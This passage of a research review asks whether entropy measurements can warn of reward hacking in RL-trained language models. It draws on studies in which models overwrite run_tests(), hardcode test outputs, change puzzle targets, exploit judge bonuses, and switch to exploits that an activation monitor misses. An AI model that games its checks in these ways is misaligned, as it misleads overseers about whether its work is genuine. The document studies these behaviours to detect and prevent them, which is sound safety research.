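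The gap between the two rates suggests that the exploit is the 7B model's most likely response on nearly every puzzle, but that other responses still have a fair amount of probability. A model that had collapsed completely onto one response would give the same result at both settings. Some of the missing 11 points may also be failed exploits, since a response counts only if the edited test passes and random sampling can break the code.

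The 3B model cheats at matching rates under greedy decoding and sampling, which is hard to explain if it cheats 60% of the time on each puzzle. If a single token determined whether it cheats, greedy decoding would turn that 60% tendency into cheating nearly every time. A simpler explanation is that the model almost always cheats on about 60% of the puzzles and almost never on the rest. In one sample response, which is consistent with this, the model tries three expressions for a target of 57, fails each time, and then sets the target to 175, the value of its last attempt. If that is typical, the model's strategy entropy on any one puzzle is close to zero, although its pooled value (0.67 nats) is higher than the 7B model's (0.42). But the rates would also match if the model had a 60% tendency on each puzzle and the choice depended on many small steps in its reasoning. Sampling several responses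 per puzzle would distinguish these explanations.

The two exploits should also affect token entropy differently. Once a model changes the target, nearly any legal expression passes if the model computes its value correctly, whereas an honest answer must be one of the few expressions that reach the original target. The 3B model's cheating also reads like an ordinary attempt until the last lines. By the chain rule, token entropy should therefore fall little or not at all with the 3B model's exploit, and more with the 7B model's fixed edit. This is a prediction, since Khalifa and colleagues' case rests on exploit rates, not token entropies. The models also differ in size and training history, so a difference in entropy could not be attributed to the loophole alone.

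An exploit can also take a fixed form on each task without sharing any text across tasks. After training on the puzzles, the models cheated more on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, mostly by hardcoding the tests they could see. One function returned 6 for the list [1, 2, 3], 14 for [1, 4, 9] and 0 for everything else. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that a language-model judge marked as cheating rose from 4% to 41% in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) describes a similar pattern in test suites used as rewards for code. The wrong programs that pass differ from task to task, but each one passes every time it appears. A model that learned those programs could become highly predictable on each task, and a search for one repeated phrase across tasks would still find nothing.

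### When low entropy is itself the exploit

Entropy is bound to fall if the reward measures the model's own confidence. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained models to write programs without running any tests during training. The reward was one of four measures of the model's confidence: the negative of the mean token entropy, the mean log-probability of the tokens it wrote, the gap between its two most likely tokens, or the distance of its distributions from a uniform one. Such rewards are used in the hope that confident answers are more often correct, which is the same calibration that makes entropy fall in healthy training.

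The token-entropy reward worked at first. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it reached 16.6% accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming problems, at step 30, compared with 15.4% at step 100 for a GRPO run with real tests as its reward. But accuracy under all four confidence rewards then levelled off or declined, and the worst ended at 9.3%. The next table compares the runs on entropy per token (estimated from the log-probabilities of the sampled tokens), length and repetition.

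| Measure | Start (about step 10) | Confidence rewards, step 100 | Real tests, step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy per token (nats) | 1.05 | 0.10–0.21 | 0.92 |
| Response length (tokens) | about 7,300 | 731–1,049 | about 5,300 |
| Repetition ratio | 0.001 | 0.017–0.030 | 0.002 |

Per-token entropy times response length roughly measures the uncertainty of a whole response. This product drops from about 7,700 nats to 220 or less under the confidence rewards, but only to about 4,900 with real tests.

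Collapsed runs produced both short and long responses. Under the token-entropy reward, responses shrank to fewer than 1,400 tokens in runs with 8 or 12 samples per prompt, but grew to about 8,100 in a run with 16 samples, just under the 8,192-token limit. In a run with three updates per batch instead of one, responses reached 8,174 tokens at an entropy of about 0.007 nats per token, and accuracy fell to 8.3%. Because the reward is an average over tokens, short and long responses can both score well if their tokens are predictable. A response in the three-update run had a total entropy of only about 57 nats, despite being eight times as long as the short collapsed ones.

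Jin and colleagues attribute the direction of collapse to the strength of the training signal, which rises with the number of samples. This explanation is uncertain because their main comparison also used 16 samples, yet responses in its token-entropy run were shrinking by step 100. Their ablations do show that response length is a poor guide to this exploit, since the same reward can make responses longer or shorter.

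In these runs, entropy and reward track each other closely. Falling entropy therefore gives no warning beyond the reward, and someone who trusted the reward would see steady progress. The problem showed up in accuracy and in the relation between confidence and correctness. By step 105, the confidence-trained models had become more confident in both their right and wrong programs, so confidence separated the two less well than it did in the model trained on real tests.

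Healthy training can move in the same direction, but less far. With real tests, three updates per batch and a much looser clipping rule, entropy was 0.66 and responses had shortened to about 3,600 tokens. Accuracy was 17.7%, the best of the runs used to compare one and three updates per batch.

A collapsed model's entropy is also a poor guide to whether it can recover. Jin and colleagues took collapsed models from step 105 and trained them for 40 more steps on real tests. A model previously trained on the token-entropy reward started at an entropy of about 0.13 and reached 14.8% accuracy, close to the 15.4% of a model that had trained on tests from the beginning. A model previously trained on the reward based on distance from uniform started at about 0.14 but reached only 12.0%.

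### When entropy recovers and the behaviour does not

In the opposite case, an exploit persists while token entropy goes back up. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained Qwen3 models on household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation where an agent has up to 50 steps to, for example, find an object and put it somewhere. The agent received 10 points for success, nothing for failure, and a small reward at each step for improving its prediction of its next observation. The title refers to the old puzzle of why an agent that minimises surprise wouldn't go and sit in a dark room, where nothing unexpected happens.

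The prediction reward was meant to be harmless because it could never total more than 0.1 points per episode, against 10 for success. GRPO's normalisation removed this protection. When all four attempts in a group failed, their rewards differed mainly in the prediction terms. GRPO divides these differences by the standard deviation of the rewards, so scaling the prediction reward by any factor scales both, and the factor cancels. In these groups, advantages reached between 5 and 9 in size whether the prediction reward's coefficient was 0.01, 0.03 or 0.1. Without the division, they stayed around 0.1.

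In the 4B and 8B models, success first rose above the ordinary run's level at the same point in training, peaking at 34.4% and 40.6%. It began a steady decline between training steps 45 and 50, then reached zero and stayed there, with perfect prediction accuracy and every episode running to the 50-step limit. The 1.7B model had no early gain and reached zero by step 30. Removing the division by the standard deviation from the start of training prevented the collapse in the 4B model, which ended at 51.6% success, compared with 49.5% for the run without a prediction reward.

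The final phase meets the definition of exploit lock-in. The 1.7B model trained for another 120 steps on the same reward without recovering. In a 4B run that had already collapsed, Wang removed the division 70 steps after success first hit zero, and success was still zero in all 11 evaluations over the next 50 steps.

Token entropy fell on the way into the collapse but rose again during this phase. It settled at 0.39 nats in the 1.7B model, 0.44 in the 4B model and 0.52 in the 8B model, the same order as the entropies of the reference models they started from. Training included a small penalty for drifting from the reference model, and Wang considers the rebound consistent with that penalty. Once every prediction is right, the prediction reward stops varying and hardly affects the update. Since there are no successes either, the penalty is one of the few remaining influences on the token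 probabilities.

Wang replayed a collapsed 1.7B model and a healthy one of the same size for 12 episodes each. The collapsed agent visited 1.25 locations per episode, compared with 4.6 for the healthy agent, and the entropy of the locations it visited was 0.09, compared with 0.91. It repeated its previous action 93% of the time, compared with 21%. But it made fewer invalid moves (0.5% against 17.3%), so a monitor that counted formatting errors would have rated it the better agent.

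The chain rule accounts for this if S stands for the agent's sequence of actions instead of a broad label like "exploit". The uncertainty over actions nearly vanishes, while the wording around each action can vary as much as before.

Another of Wang's 8B runs had the opposite entropy pattern. The model learned to predict observations through an ordinary supervised loss, which trains it directly on the correct text, instead of through a prediction reward. Success also fell to zero and stayed there for 27 consecutive evaluations, but entropy dropped from 0.45 to 0.03, and the text the agent wrote at each step shrank from 179 tokens to 36. Because the pressure came from the supervised loss, this is not a reward exploit in the strict sense. It still shows that models of the same size, on the same tasks, can be stuck at zero success with an entropy of either 0.52 or 0.03.

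Entropy in Wang's successful runs sometimes fell below the level at which the collapsed runs ended. The rescued 4B run reached 0.095 while its success rate was climbing, and a 4B run with the supervised loss reached 0.04 just before its success rate jumped from 28% to 59%. Most of these experiments used a single random seed, and all the main comparisons used one family of models, so the exact values may not carry over. The gap between token entropy and behaviour is too large for differences between seeds to explain, although the replay covered only the smallest model.

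### What exploits have in common

Final token entropy does not sort the runs into healthy and exploited ones.

| Run | Token entropy | Length | True performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, token-entropy reward, three updates per batch | 0.007 | 8,174 tokens | 8.3% |
| Agent (8B), supervised prediction loss | 0.03 | 36 tokens per step | 0% |
| Code, confidence rewards, step 100 | 0.10–0.21 | 731–1,049 tokens | Below the run with real tests |
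| Agent (8B), prediction reward | 0.52 | 50-step limit | 0% |
| Code, real tests, three updates per batch | 0.66 | about 3,600 tokens | 17.7% |

The agent whose success rate stayed at zero had more than twice the entropy of the short-answer code models, and not much less than the best code model. Comparing entropy across tasks is crude, because each model starts from a different level. But the 8B agent runs used the same starting model and tasks, and the two failures still ended at opposite extremes of entropy.

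The proxy and the true objective diverged in every exploit. Prediction accuracy reached 100% while success fell to zero, and confidence rose while coding accuracy stalled or fell. In the puzzle experiments, the true reward levelled off as cheating began in the two models trained with reinforcement learning alone, and it dropped in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, which had first been fine-tuned. Most of the models' behaviour also became less varied, as they rewrote the same function, repeated an action or repeated text. The 3B puzzle model's behaviour may have narrowed too, if its cheating depends on the puzzle. But behaviour also narrows when a model has learned the right method, so interpreting the narrowing requires checking which behaviour the model has settled on.

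Whether token entropy rose or fell depended on the exploit, as did response length, the effect of temperature and whether any fall lasted. An entropy alarm tuned on the confidence rewards would trigger on a deep, lasting fall, so it would not have flagged Wang's collapsed agents by the end of their training.

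## Does entropy fall before hacking begins or after?

In most training runs, entropy probably falls before hacking begins, because most of the usual fall happens early and hacking takes longer to appear. But an early fall is a poor warning sign, since it also happens in runs that never hack. No study appears to have tested how well policy entropy predicts the onset of hacking, so the evidence on timing comes from comparing when hacking began in a few well-documented experiments with how entropy usually changes during training.

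### When hacking begins

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, an open 4-billion-parameter model, on medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a collection of interview-style programming exercises. A solution that passed the tests earned 3 points, and code that compiled earned 0.5. The prompt mentioned that a function called run_tests() would check the answer. If a response defined its own run_tests(), that version replaced the real one. Each run had 400 GRPO steps, with 16 responses to each of 16 prompts per step. They ran every experiment with ten random seeds, which mainly changed the order of the training problems.

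In these experiments, a model counts as hacking once its exploits outnumber its correct responses. All ten runs on the standard problems reached that point when no monitor intervened. In an earlier, 200-step version of the experiment, the model found the loophole after about 80 to 100 steps. It had hacked or tried to hack in only 0.09% of its responses before training, so it learned to do so regularly during the run.

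Easier problems delay hacking and sometimes prevent it. The starting model solved 20% of the standard training problems. On an easier set, where it solved 49%, only six of the ten runs hacked, and hacking began about 70 steps later on average. Wong and colleagues then continued these runs from 400 to 800 steps and saw hardly any change, so the four runs that hadn't hacked were not just slow to start.

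Some exploits have no clear starting point. In another of their environments, the model answers patients' questions and earns partial credit for agreeing with a patient's mistaken diagnosis. The model sometimes agreed with mistaken diagnoses before training, so they measured how far each intervention reduced the hack rate instead of counting the runs that hacked. A training signal can't precede an exploit that the starting model already uses, but it could still precede an increase in how often the model uses it.

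Hacking began much sooner in *From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026), which also used LeetCode problems and let models overwrite run_tests(). Wu and Tang trained Phi-4-mini-instruct (about 4 billion parameters) and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for 200 GRPO steps with five seeds each. From the first step, the models tried to rewrite the tests in many responses, but these attempts mostly failed because the rewritten tests still checked the answer and the model's solution didn't pass. Between about steps 10 and 25, the models went back to solving the problems. From about step 25, they rewrote the tests again, this time with print statements that cannot fail, and these exploits came to dominate the samples.

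The pattern was the same in all five seeds for both models. Hacking begins at step 25 if it means successful exploits, but at step 0 if it includes failed attempts. A fall in entropy could come before the successful exploits but not before the first attempts.

Wu and Tang attribute the return to hacking to a shortage of honest reward. When they switched to easy and medium problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them and never returned to hacking, while Llama solved fewer and did return to it. They also limited how many correct responses could contribute to each update, at values from 50 down to 10 of the 256 sampled. Lower limits shortened the honest phase and led both models to hack sooner.

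CHERRL, a test environment for reward hacking, dates the start of hacking in a similar way when the rewards come from a language-model judge. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on two datasets, VerInstruct (following instructions) and HealthBench (health questions). One judge scored each response against a written list of criteria. A second judge added up to 0.5 points if the response had a particular feature: certain words, a blessing phrase, praise of itself, or a fixed format. The first judge's score measures the quality of the response, so the gap between that score and the total reward measures how far the model is exploiting the bonus.

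Hacking counted as having begun once the gap was wide enough and enough high-scoring responses had the rewarded feature. The onset date was the most common one across 12 combinations of thresholds. Six of the eight runs hacked.

| Task | Rewarded feature | Onset step | Range across thresholds | Odds ratio in first 60 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health questions | Blessing phrases | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
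| Health questions | Certain words | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| Instructions | Certain words | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| Instructions | Fixed format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| Health questions | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |
| Instructions | Blessing phrases | No hacking | – | – |
| Health questions | Fixed format | No hacking | – | – |

An odds ratio above 1 means that the rewarded feature was more common in successful responses than in unsuccessful ones, so ordinary learning reinforces it. Within each task, hacking began later in runs with lower ratios. There were only three runs per task, but this pattern suggests that data from before any hacking can help predict when it will start. Unlike entropy, the ratio can be calculated only if we know which feature the judge favours.

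In the format run, the onset of hacking falls anywhere between steps 301 and 443 depending on the thresholds, so a drop in entropy at step 350 could come before or after it. Qwen3-4B had trouble producing this format even when asked directly, succeeding 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for each of the other three features.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the two runs that did not hack stayed clean because the rewarded behaviour was too rare for the model to discover in the time available. They did not test this explanation, but they think the model might have found the behaviour with many more steps. These runs are therefore weaker controls than the four clean LeetCode runs, which stayed clean when training continued to 800 steps.

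### Why an early fall is not a warning

The runs behind Cui and colleagues' entropy law lasted about 240 training steps. About three-quarters of the fall in entropy came by step 20 and nearly all of it by step 80. Where the start of hacking has been dated, it came at about step 25 in the rebound experiments, steps 80 to 100 in the short LeetCode runs, and steps 68 to 478 in CHERRL. If entropy fell on the same schedule in the hacking runs, most of the fall would have come before hacking began in nearly all of them.

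This comparison is rough because Cui and colleagues used other models and tasks, and a training step does not change every model by the same amount. Both LeetCode experiments also raised the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps, which would delay the fall in entropy. Some runs have no early collapse, such as the programming run that Jin and colleagues trained on real tests.

Suppose, however, that entropy had fallen far enough by step 40 to set off an alarm in all eight CHERRL runs. The alarm would come before all six onsets, by between 28 and 438 steps and by 212 on average. But it would also go off in both clean runs, so a timer set to step 40 would do just as well. In the easier LeetCode runs, an alarm that always went off would be right six times out of ten, because that is the share of runs that hacked.

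A more demanding test is whether entropy falls earlier when hacking starts earlier. Wu and Tang brought hacking forward by limiting honest reward, without changing the model or the exploit. If entropy fell at the same step under every limit, the fall would reflect something other than the approach of hacking. If it fell earlier, the result would still need careful interpretation, because the limit also changes how much the model learns from its correct answers.

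Across tasks of different difficulty, a large early fall in entropy could even predict later or less hacking. Cui and colleagues' covariance measurements suggest that healthy training should lower entropy fastest on problems the model mostly solves, and hacking came late or not at all on those problems. On very hard problems, few responses earn the main reward, so entropy might stay high until the exploit starts earning reward, then fall as hacking spreads. Nobody has tested either prediction in runs where the start of hacking was dated.

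The standard LeetCode runs were probably somewhere in between. The model solved 20% of the training problems at the start and about 35% when hacking broke out, so some of the sharpening before then would have come from learning to solve more problems.

The early spread of an exploit is also unlikely to cause a large fall in entropy by itself. Even in the earlier invented example, where the stereotyped exploit has an entropy of 0.05 nats per token and honest answers have 0.30, the average falls only gradually as the exploit spreads.

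| Share of exploits | Average token entropy | Fall from 0.300 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.288 | 4% |
| 25% | 0.239 | 20% |
| 50% | 0.176 | 41% |

A study that defines onset as a 50% hacking rate would show a sizeable fall in entropy before onset, even though hacking already under way caused the fall. With onset at 5%, the exploit would have lowered entropy by only 4%, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation between steps.

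A warning would help most between a model's first exploit and the point where the exploit takes over, and the reward affects how long that interval lasts. In a variant of the LeetCode experiment, Wong and colleagues gave partial credit for each test passed. Models found the exploit no later, but it took longer to take over, probably because the first 50 exploits earned smaller advantages. The delay in onset was not statistically significant.

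### What a real precursor looks like

Other signals rise before hacking becomes common, and one study tested whether such a signal improves on the current hack rate as a predictor. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct with GRPO on competition programming problems. The reward came from an incomplete set of tests with three known loopholes, such as returning an object that compares as equal to anything. The researchers used a complete set of tests, kept out of training, to measure whether the solutions worked.

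They called the combination of three abilities PRIME: judging whether a solution is correct, predicting whether the limited tests would accept it, and explaining how it could pass without solving the task. At each checkpoint, they tested each ability in turn on the same problems and candidate solutions. Two other language models graded the replies from 0 to 5. The joint score was the share of known exploits on which the model scored at least 4 for all three.

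The paper defines hack onset as a hack rate of at least 25% at two consecutive evaluations, which the model reached at about step 164. The table shows what happened before then. The dates for the joint score and hack onset are averages over runs.

| Step | Event | Steps before hack onset |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | Judging correctness passes its threshold | 137 |
| 40 | The model submits an exploit in a traced example, with reasoning that calls it correct | 124 |
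| 47 | Predicting what the tests accept passes its threshold | 117 |
| About 100 | The pass rate on the complete tests peaks at 49%, before falling to 12% | About 64 |
| 103 | Explaining the exploit passes its threshold | 61 |
| 124 | The joint score passes its threshold | 40 |
| 164 | Hack onset | 0 |

The ability to judge whether code works had the longest lead over hacking but was the least informative about it. Any programme of training on code should teach a model this ability, and in this study it was only weakly correlated (0.28) with being able to explain an exploit. A long lead therefore doesn't prove that a signal is useful, and the same applies to an early fall in entropy.

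The joint score's 40-step lead is measured to the point when hacking becomes common. In the traced example, the model submitted an exploit at step 40, long before it could reliably explain how the exploit worked. Its performance on the complete tests peaked about 24 steps before the joint score passed its threshold, although an engineer could recognise the peak only after performance had begun to decline.

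The strongest evidence for the joint score is that it helps predict later hacking even when the current hack rate is known. Beigi and colleagues sorted 200 checkpoints from before hack onset by their current hack rate and joint score, then looked at the hack rate 20 steps later.

| Joint score now | Hack rate now below 5% | Hack rate now in between | Hack rate now 15–30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 12% | 25% |
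| Middle | 18% | 31% | 48% |
| High | 37% | 56% | 63% |

At the same current hack rate, a higher joint score always went with more hacking later. A model that hardly hacked but had a high score was hacking 37% of the time 20 steps later, more than a model that was already hacking 15–30% of the time but had a low score. To be more than an accompaniment, entropy would also have to predict later hacking among models with the same current hack rate.

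The comparison holds the current hack rate fixed but not the training step. Joint scores rise during training, so checkpoints with high scores tend to be later and closer to onset, and the step number alone might predict some of the difference. Experiments that changed the reward partly address this. Beigi and colleagues copied the model at step 180 and continued training each copy with a different reward. When they left only one loophole open, the model's ability to explain that exploit rose 12 to 17 steps before the exploit spread. Under random rewards, the joint score fell from 0.74 towards 0.15, its level in honest models. The step number alone would not have predicted either change.

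The joint score is a poor guide to whether a model is currently hacking. When the reward switched to the complete tests, the hack rate fell from 40% to 3%, but the score stayed at about 0.73. An alarm based on it would have kept sounding after the model had mostly stopped hacking. There was still some reason for concern, because hacking returned to the onset level within 22 steps after the faulty reward was restored, compared with 164 steps the first time.

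The score has other limits when used on a new run. Its thresholds are descriptive, although the order stayed the same at nearby values. It needs a collection of known exploits to ask about, and all the tests were on code. Related signals in the model's internal activations passed their thresholds at about steps 22, 43 and 96, slightly ahead of the replies. But those signals were derived from a checkpoint at step 200, after hacking had begun, so they could only forecast hacking in a later run.

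Removing the activation signals reduced hacking by 26 percentage points, while accuracy on ordinary coding fell only from 61% to 59%. The intervention also reduced partly correct solutions that passed the limited tests, so its effect was not specific to hacking. It is still evidence of a causal link between the signals and hacking. No one has shown such a link for the usual early fall in entropy.

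Some signals are specific to hacking but do not precede it. Wu and Tang built a "shortcut" score from pairs of sentences outside programming, in which one sentence favoured an illegitimate easy route and the other the proper one. The score measured how closely the model's activations resembled those for the shortcut sentences. It ranked a hacking response above a non-hacking one about 97% of the time. It stayed level in runs without the loophole and rose together with the hack rate in hacking runs. The score is therefore useful for detecting hacking, but Wu and Tang did not show that it rises before hacking begins.

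Wong and colleagues found another change that came after hacking. When they penalised responses that an activation-based monitor flagged, the models first adopted exploits that the monitor already missed. The models' activations did not shift in a way that lowered the monitor's scores until hacking had become dominant. Someone who examined only the final model would see both changes but could not tell which came first.

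### What the entropy records show

The experiments that record when hacking began track rewards, types of response and monitor scores, but they do not test whether entropy predicts hacking. Direct evidence on whether entropy falls before or after hacking begins is therefore limited to a few runs that went wrong in unusual ways.

Wong and colleagues saw entropy collapse in 12 of their 670 runs, alongside a general breakdown in the responses. In a typical case, a monitor penalised many responses, including harmless ones, but a few useless answers escaped the penalty and so scored better than ordinary wrong answers. GRPO reinforced them until the model produced little else, and correctness fell to zero at about step 250 in one run. They attribute the entropy collapse to rewards falling to nearly the same low value. A warning based on that collapse would have come during the breakdown at the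 earliest.

They count these cases as a way of exploiting the monitor, but the same breakdown occurred in a run without the run_tests() loophole, where the model received partial credit for each test passed. Its responses suddenly grew until all of them hit the length limit. An entropy alarm that went off in that run would have detected a real problem, but not a reward exploit.

Wang's household agents provide the closest thing to an entropy curve around an exploit whose timing is known. Their token entropy fell leading into the collapse and later recovered. In Jin and colleagues' runs with confidence rewards, low entropy was itself the exploit, so it could not precede the exploit.

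The text of the responses is a better-tested source for dating the onset of hacking than any entropy log. Wang and colleagues gave a language-model agent the prompts, responses and total scores from the six hacking runs in CHERRL, but not the separate bonus. The better version of the agent gave onset estimates that were off from the reference onsets by 20 steps on average. Simpler monitors that read a few responses at fixed steps found no hacking in three of the six runs, and showing them the scores did not help. The agent analyzed complete logs after the runs, so its accuracy does not show that it could have detected hacking in time to act on it.

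The easier LeetCode runs would make a good test of whether entropy predicts hacking, because six hacked and four did not, although all ten shared a model, a loophole and a training method. Wong and colleagues have released the environments and trained with a modified version of verl, which can calculate entropy. They report 8 to 12 GPU-hours per run, so repeating all ten would take about 80 to 120. If six runs hacked again and four did not, a measure chosen in advance would have a 1 in 210 chance of separating the two groups perfectly by luck.

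The comparison would have to use entropy at the same training steps in every run, before any of the six runs began to hack. Comparing the six runs' entropy just before hacking began with the clean runs' final entropy would confound hacking with training length. If entropy did separate the runs, the next step would be to compare checkpoints with the same hack rate, as in the PRIME study, and from the same training step.

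## Do the prompts on which entropy falls reveal more than the average?

The prompts on which entropy falls can probably reveal more than the average, but only for exploits that look alike on many prompts. The average can fall by the same amount whether a model is becoming more certain on problems it already sometimes solves or adopting a trick on problems it cannot solve. No published study appears to have compared per-prompt entropy with labelled hacks.

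### Where entropy should fall

Since a GRPO group with equal rewards produces no update, what matters is how often a group contains both successes and failures. If the model solves a prompt with probability p, a group of 16 does so with probability

1 − p¹⁶ − (1 − p)¹⁶

This is 0 for a prompt the model never solves, 15% at p = 0.01, 56% at p = 0.05 and almost 100% at p = 0.5. Healthy training therefore acts most directly on prompts the model sometimes solves, so entropy should fall there first. On a prompt the model never solves, entropy can change only when training on other prompts changes the shared weights.

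An exploit removes that barrier, because the first time the verifier accepts a trick on an unsolved prompt, that response gets an advantage of about +3.75 if it is the only success in a group of 16. Entropy on the prompt may rise while the trick is rare, as the covariance formula predicts, and then fall as the trick becomes dominant. If the same trick works everywhere, this rise and fall should happen at about the same time on unrelated prompts, and the answers should become similar.

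This fits the earlier findings that models exploited the lenient math judge only on hard prompts and that easier LeetCode problems delayed or prevented hacking.

Testing the hypothesis takes two measurements. The first is the change in each prompt's entropy, compared with the share of responses that solved the prompt before training. The second is the similarity between answers to different prompts, for example the share of an answer's five-word sequences that also occur in answers to other prompts. In the invented example below, all four prompts start with an entropy of 0.35 nats per token.

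| Prompt | Solved before training | Entropy change, healthy run | Similarity, healthy run | Entropy change, exploiting run | Similarity, exploiting run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort a list | 60% | −0.18 | 5% | −0.04 | 10% |
| Count the vowels | 30% | −0.14 | 5% | −0.06 | 14% |
| Schedule jobs | 0% | −0.04 | 6% | −0.16 | 62% |
| Colour a grid | 0% | −0.04 | 4% | −0.14 | 58% |
| Average | 22.5% | −0.10 | 5% | −0.10 | 36% |

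The average entropy falls by 0.10 nats in both runs, but the correlation between initial solve rate and entropy change is −0.98 in the healthy run and +0.95 in the exploiting one. These figures come from only four invented prompts, so they illustrate the measure without testing how well it would work.

Real prompts start at different entropies, which could produce a false alarm. Suppose unsolved prompts start at 0.40 nats and solved ones at 0.20, and healthy training halves both. The unsolved prompts then show the larger fall, as if the model were exploiting them. Dividing each prompt's entropy by its starting value avoids this false alarm.

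Training logs also give poor per-prompt entropy curves. The coding runs behind SimHack drew 16 of 992 problems at each step, so a given problem came up about once in 62 steps. The mix of prompts matters too, since Hao and colleagues found that different mathematics datasets gave different entropy curves. A fixed set of test prompts would avoid both difficulties, but sampling 16 responses to each of 64 prompts every ten steps would add 40% to the responses those runs had to generate.

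Estimating the initial solve rate takes even more samples, because a prompt that the model fails 16 times out of 16 could have a true solve rate as high as 17%. Some "unsolved" prompts would therefore be ones on which healthy learning is about to start.

### Why unrelated prompts can change together

In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) studied how an exploit on one prompt affects other prompts. Their setting was small enough to calculate every answer's probability. A transformer with about 100,000 parameters answered 64 single-digit multiplication problems, choosing among 100 two-digit strings. For each problem, the verifier accepted the right answer and one designated wrong one. They varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer but kept the verifier's error rate fixed.

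Because the problems share weights, training on a problem that accepts a wrong answer raises that answer's probability on other problems, while training on problems that reject it lowers that probability, since a rejected answer scores below the baseline. When each problem accepted a different wrong answer, the average share of rewarded probability on wrong answers fell from about 13% before training to 2.5%. When all 64 problems accepted the same one, the share ended at 16%. With a separate copy of the model for each problem, the share no longer depended on whether the problems accepted the same wrong answer.

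They also compared the directions in which different problems pull the weights, using the cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The average cosine was 0.29 for a wrong answer that all the problems shared and 0.03 for correct answers. Reinforcing a shared exploit on one prompt therefore moves the policy the same way on other prompts, as the hypothesis requires for entropy to fall on many prompts together.

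The size of the effect varied widely. With the fully shared wrong answer, the final figures for ten seeds ranged from 2% to 56%, with a median slightly below the starting level. At three times the learning rate, all ten seeds amplified the wrong answer. The experiment also exaggerates the contrast between right and wrong, because correct products have little in common, whereas correct programs share methods and layout. In a large language model, healthy learning probably pulls prompts together more than it did here.

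SimHack provides evidence from larger models. Deng and colleagues collected 325 GRPO runs on LeetCode problems, with Qwen3 models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, 33 training recipes and more than 19 million responses. The simulator keeps the probabilities of correct, hacking and other responses separately for each prompt. A simulated training step works as follows:

1. SimHack draws responses to the scheduled prompts from their current probabilities.
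2. It scores each response against the others in its group, as GRPO does.
3. Correct and hacking responses send out a signal weighted by that score. Each pairing of prompt and behaviour has a learned set of numbers for how strongly it influences others.
4. Every prompt receives the combined signal, whether or not it was in the batch, according to a second learned set of numbers.

The signal changes an offset Δ, which SimHack adds to the prompt's starting logits. Without the smoothing term that the simulator also uses, the update is

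Δ ← (1 + ηA) · Δ + ηb

where η is the learning rate, A amplifies or shrinks the shift that training has already caused, and b adds a new one. Suppose a model starts with 1% correct answers and 0.1% hacks on some prompt. An offset of 5 for hacking raises the hack rate to about 13%, and an offset of 7 raises it to about 52%. Because b can come entirely from other prompts, the rate can climb on a prompt where the verifier has never rewarded a hack.

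Across eight unseen recipes, the median onsets predicted by the simulator, SimHack, had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the actual medians, compared with 0.67 for estimates from five real runs of each recipe. SimHack's average error was 11.3%, but that includes one recipe where both methods had an error of exactly zero, probably because its runs never reached onset and so were all assigned the last step as their onset. Without that recipe, the average error is 12.9% for SimHack and 26.9% for the real runs. Accurate forecasts don't prove that hacking spreads between prompts, since a simulator that treated each prompt separately might also have done well.

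Deng and colleagues ranked prompts by how strongly a hack on each raised hacking elsewhere, as measured by b. For the top-ranked prompt, which asks how many ways there are to colour a grid, a sample response returned memorised values for three grid sizes and zero for all others. A sample for the second returned its input almost unchanged. These were not simply the most common failures. In the version of the task where the prompt shows the example tests, wrong programs that happened to pass the examples were fairly common at the start and clear hardcoding was much rarer, but hardcoding came to dominate.

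The two responses above share almost no text, so measuring similarity by counting shared word sequences would miss them. It would also miss the hardcoded solutions that followed the puzzle training. Catching these exploits requires comparing what the programs do.

Prompt order also mattered. Starting with easy problems led to earlier hacking than many other orders did. Deng and colleagues suggest that this leaves the hard problems until late, when correct answers are too rare to compete with the exploit. Orders they chose with the simulator's help delayed onset by 96.6% on average, relative to four standard ones. This fits the idea that exploits enter through unsolved prompts, but they measured behaviour and reward, not entropy. In SimHack, correct answers also spread between prompts in the same way as hacks, so prompts changing together is not by itself a sign of hacking.

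### Failures that averages hide

*When RLHF Fails* (Abahana, 2026) measured how often failures on individual prompts don't show up in the average. In RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, a learned model of human preferences supplies the reward, rather than a verifier. Abahana trained small policies, about the size of GPT-2, and had two larger language models judge how helpful their responses were. Comparing the responses to 64 prompts at successive checkpoints gave 1,920 pairs. A pair counted as reward hacking if the learned reward rose while the main judge's score fell.

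Averages can hide hacking on a substantial minority of prompts. In 3 of 12 training settings, individual prompts showed this pattern but the averages never did. The evidence is weak in one of the three, where only 1 of 128 pairs showed hacking, and more convincing in the other two, where 19 of 256 and 12 of 128 did. In the most aggressive setting, 18.8% of prompts met the definition between steps 600 and 1,000, even though the average reward fell and the judge's average score rose.

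The evidence that hacking recurs on particular prompts is much weaker. Abahana reports that 38 of the 64 prompts had more than one hacking pair and treats this as a sign of localisation. But there were 127 hacking pairs, about two per prompt, and if they had fallen on prompts at random, about 38 prompts would have had more than one. The most on any prompt was five, and by chance about three prompts would have had at least that many.

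Abahana also trained a model to predict which pairs would show hacking, using only measurements from the earlier checkpoint. These included the reward, the judges' scores, response length, word diversity and repetition, but not entropy. The model reached a ROC-AUC of 0.821, so it ranked a random hacking pair above a random non-hacking pair 82% of the time. At the chosen threshold it caught 79% of the hacking pairs, but five out of six alarms were false.

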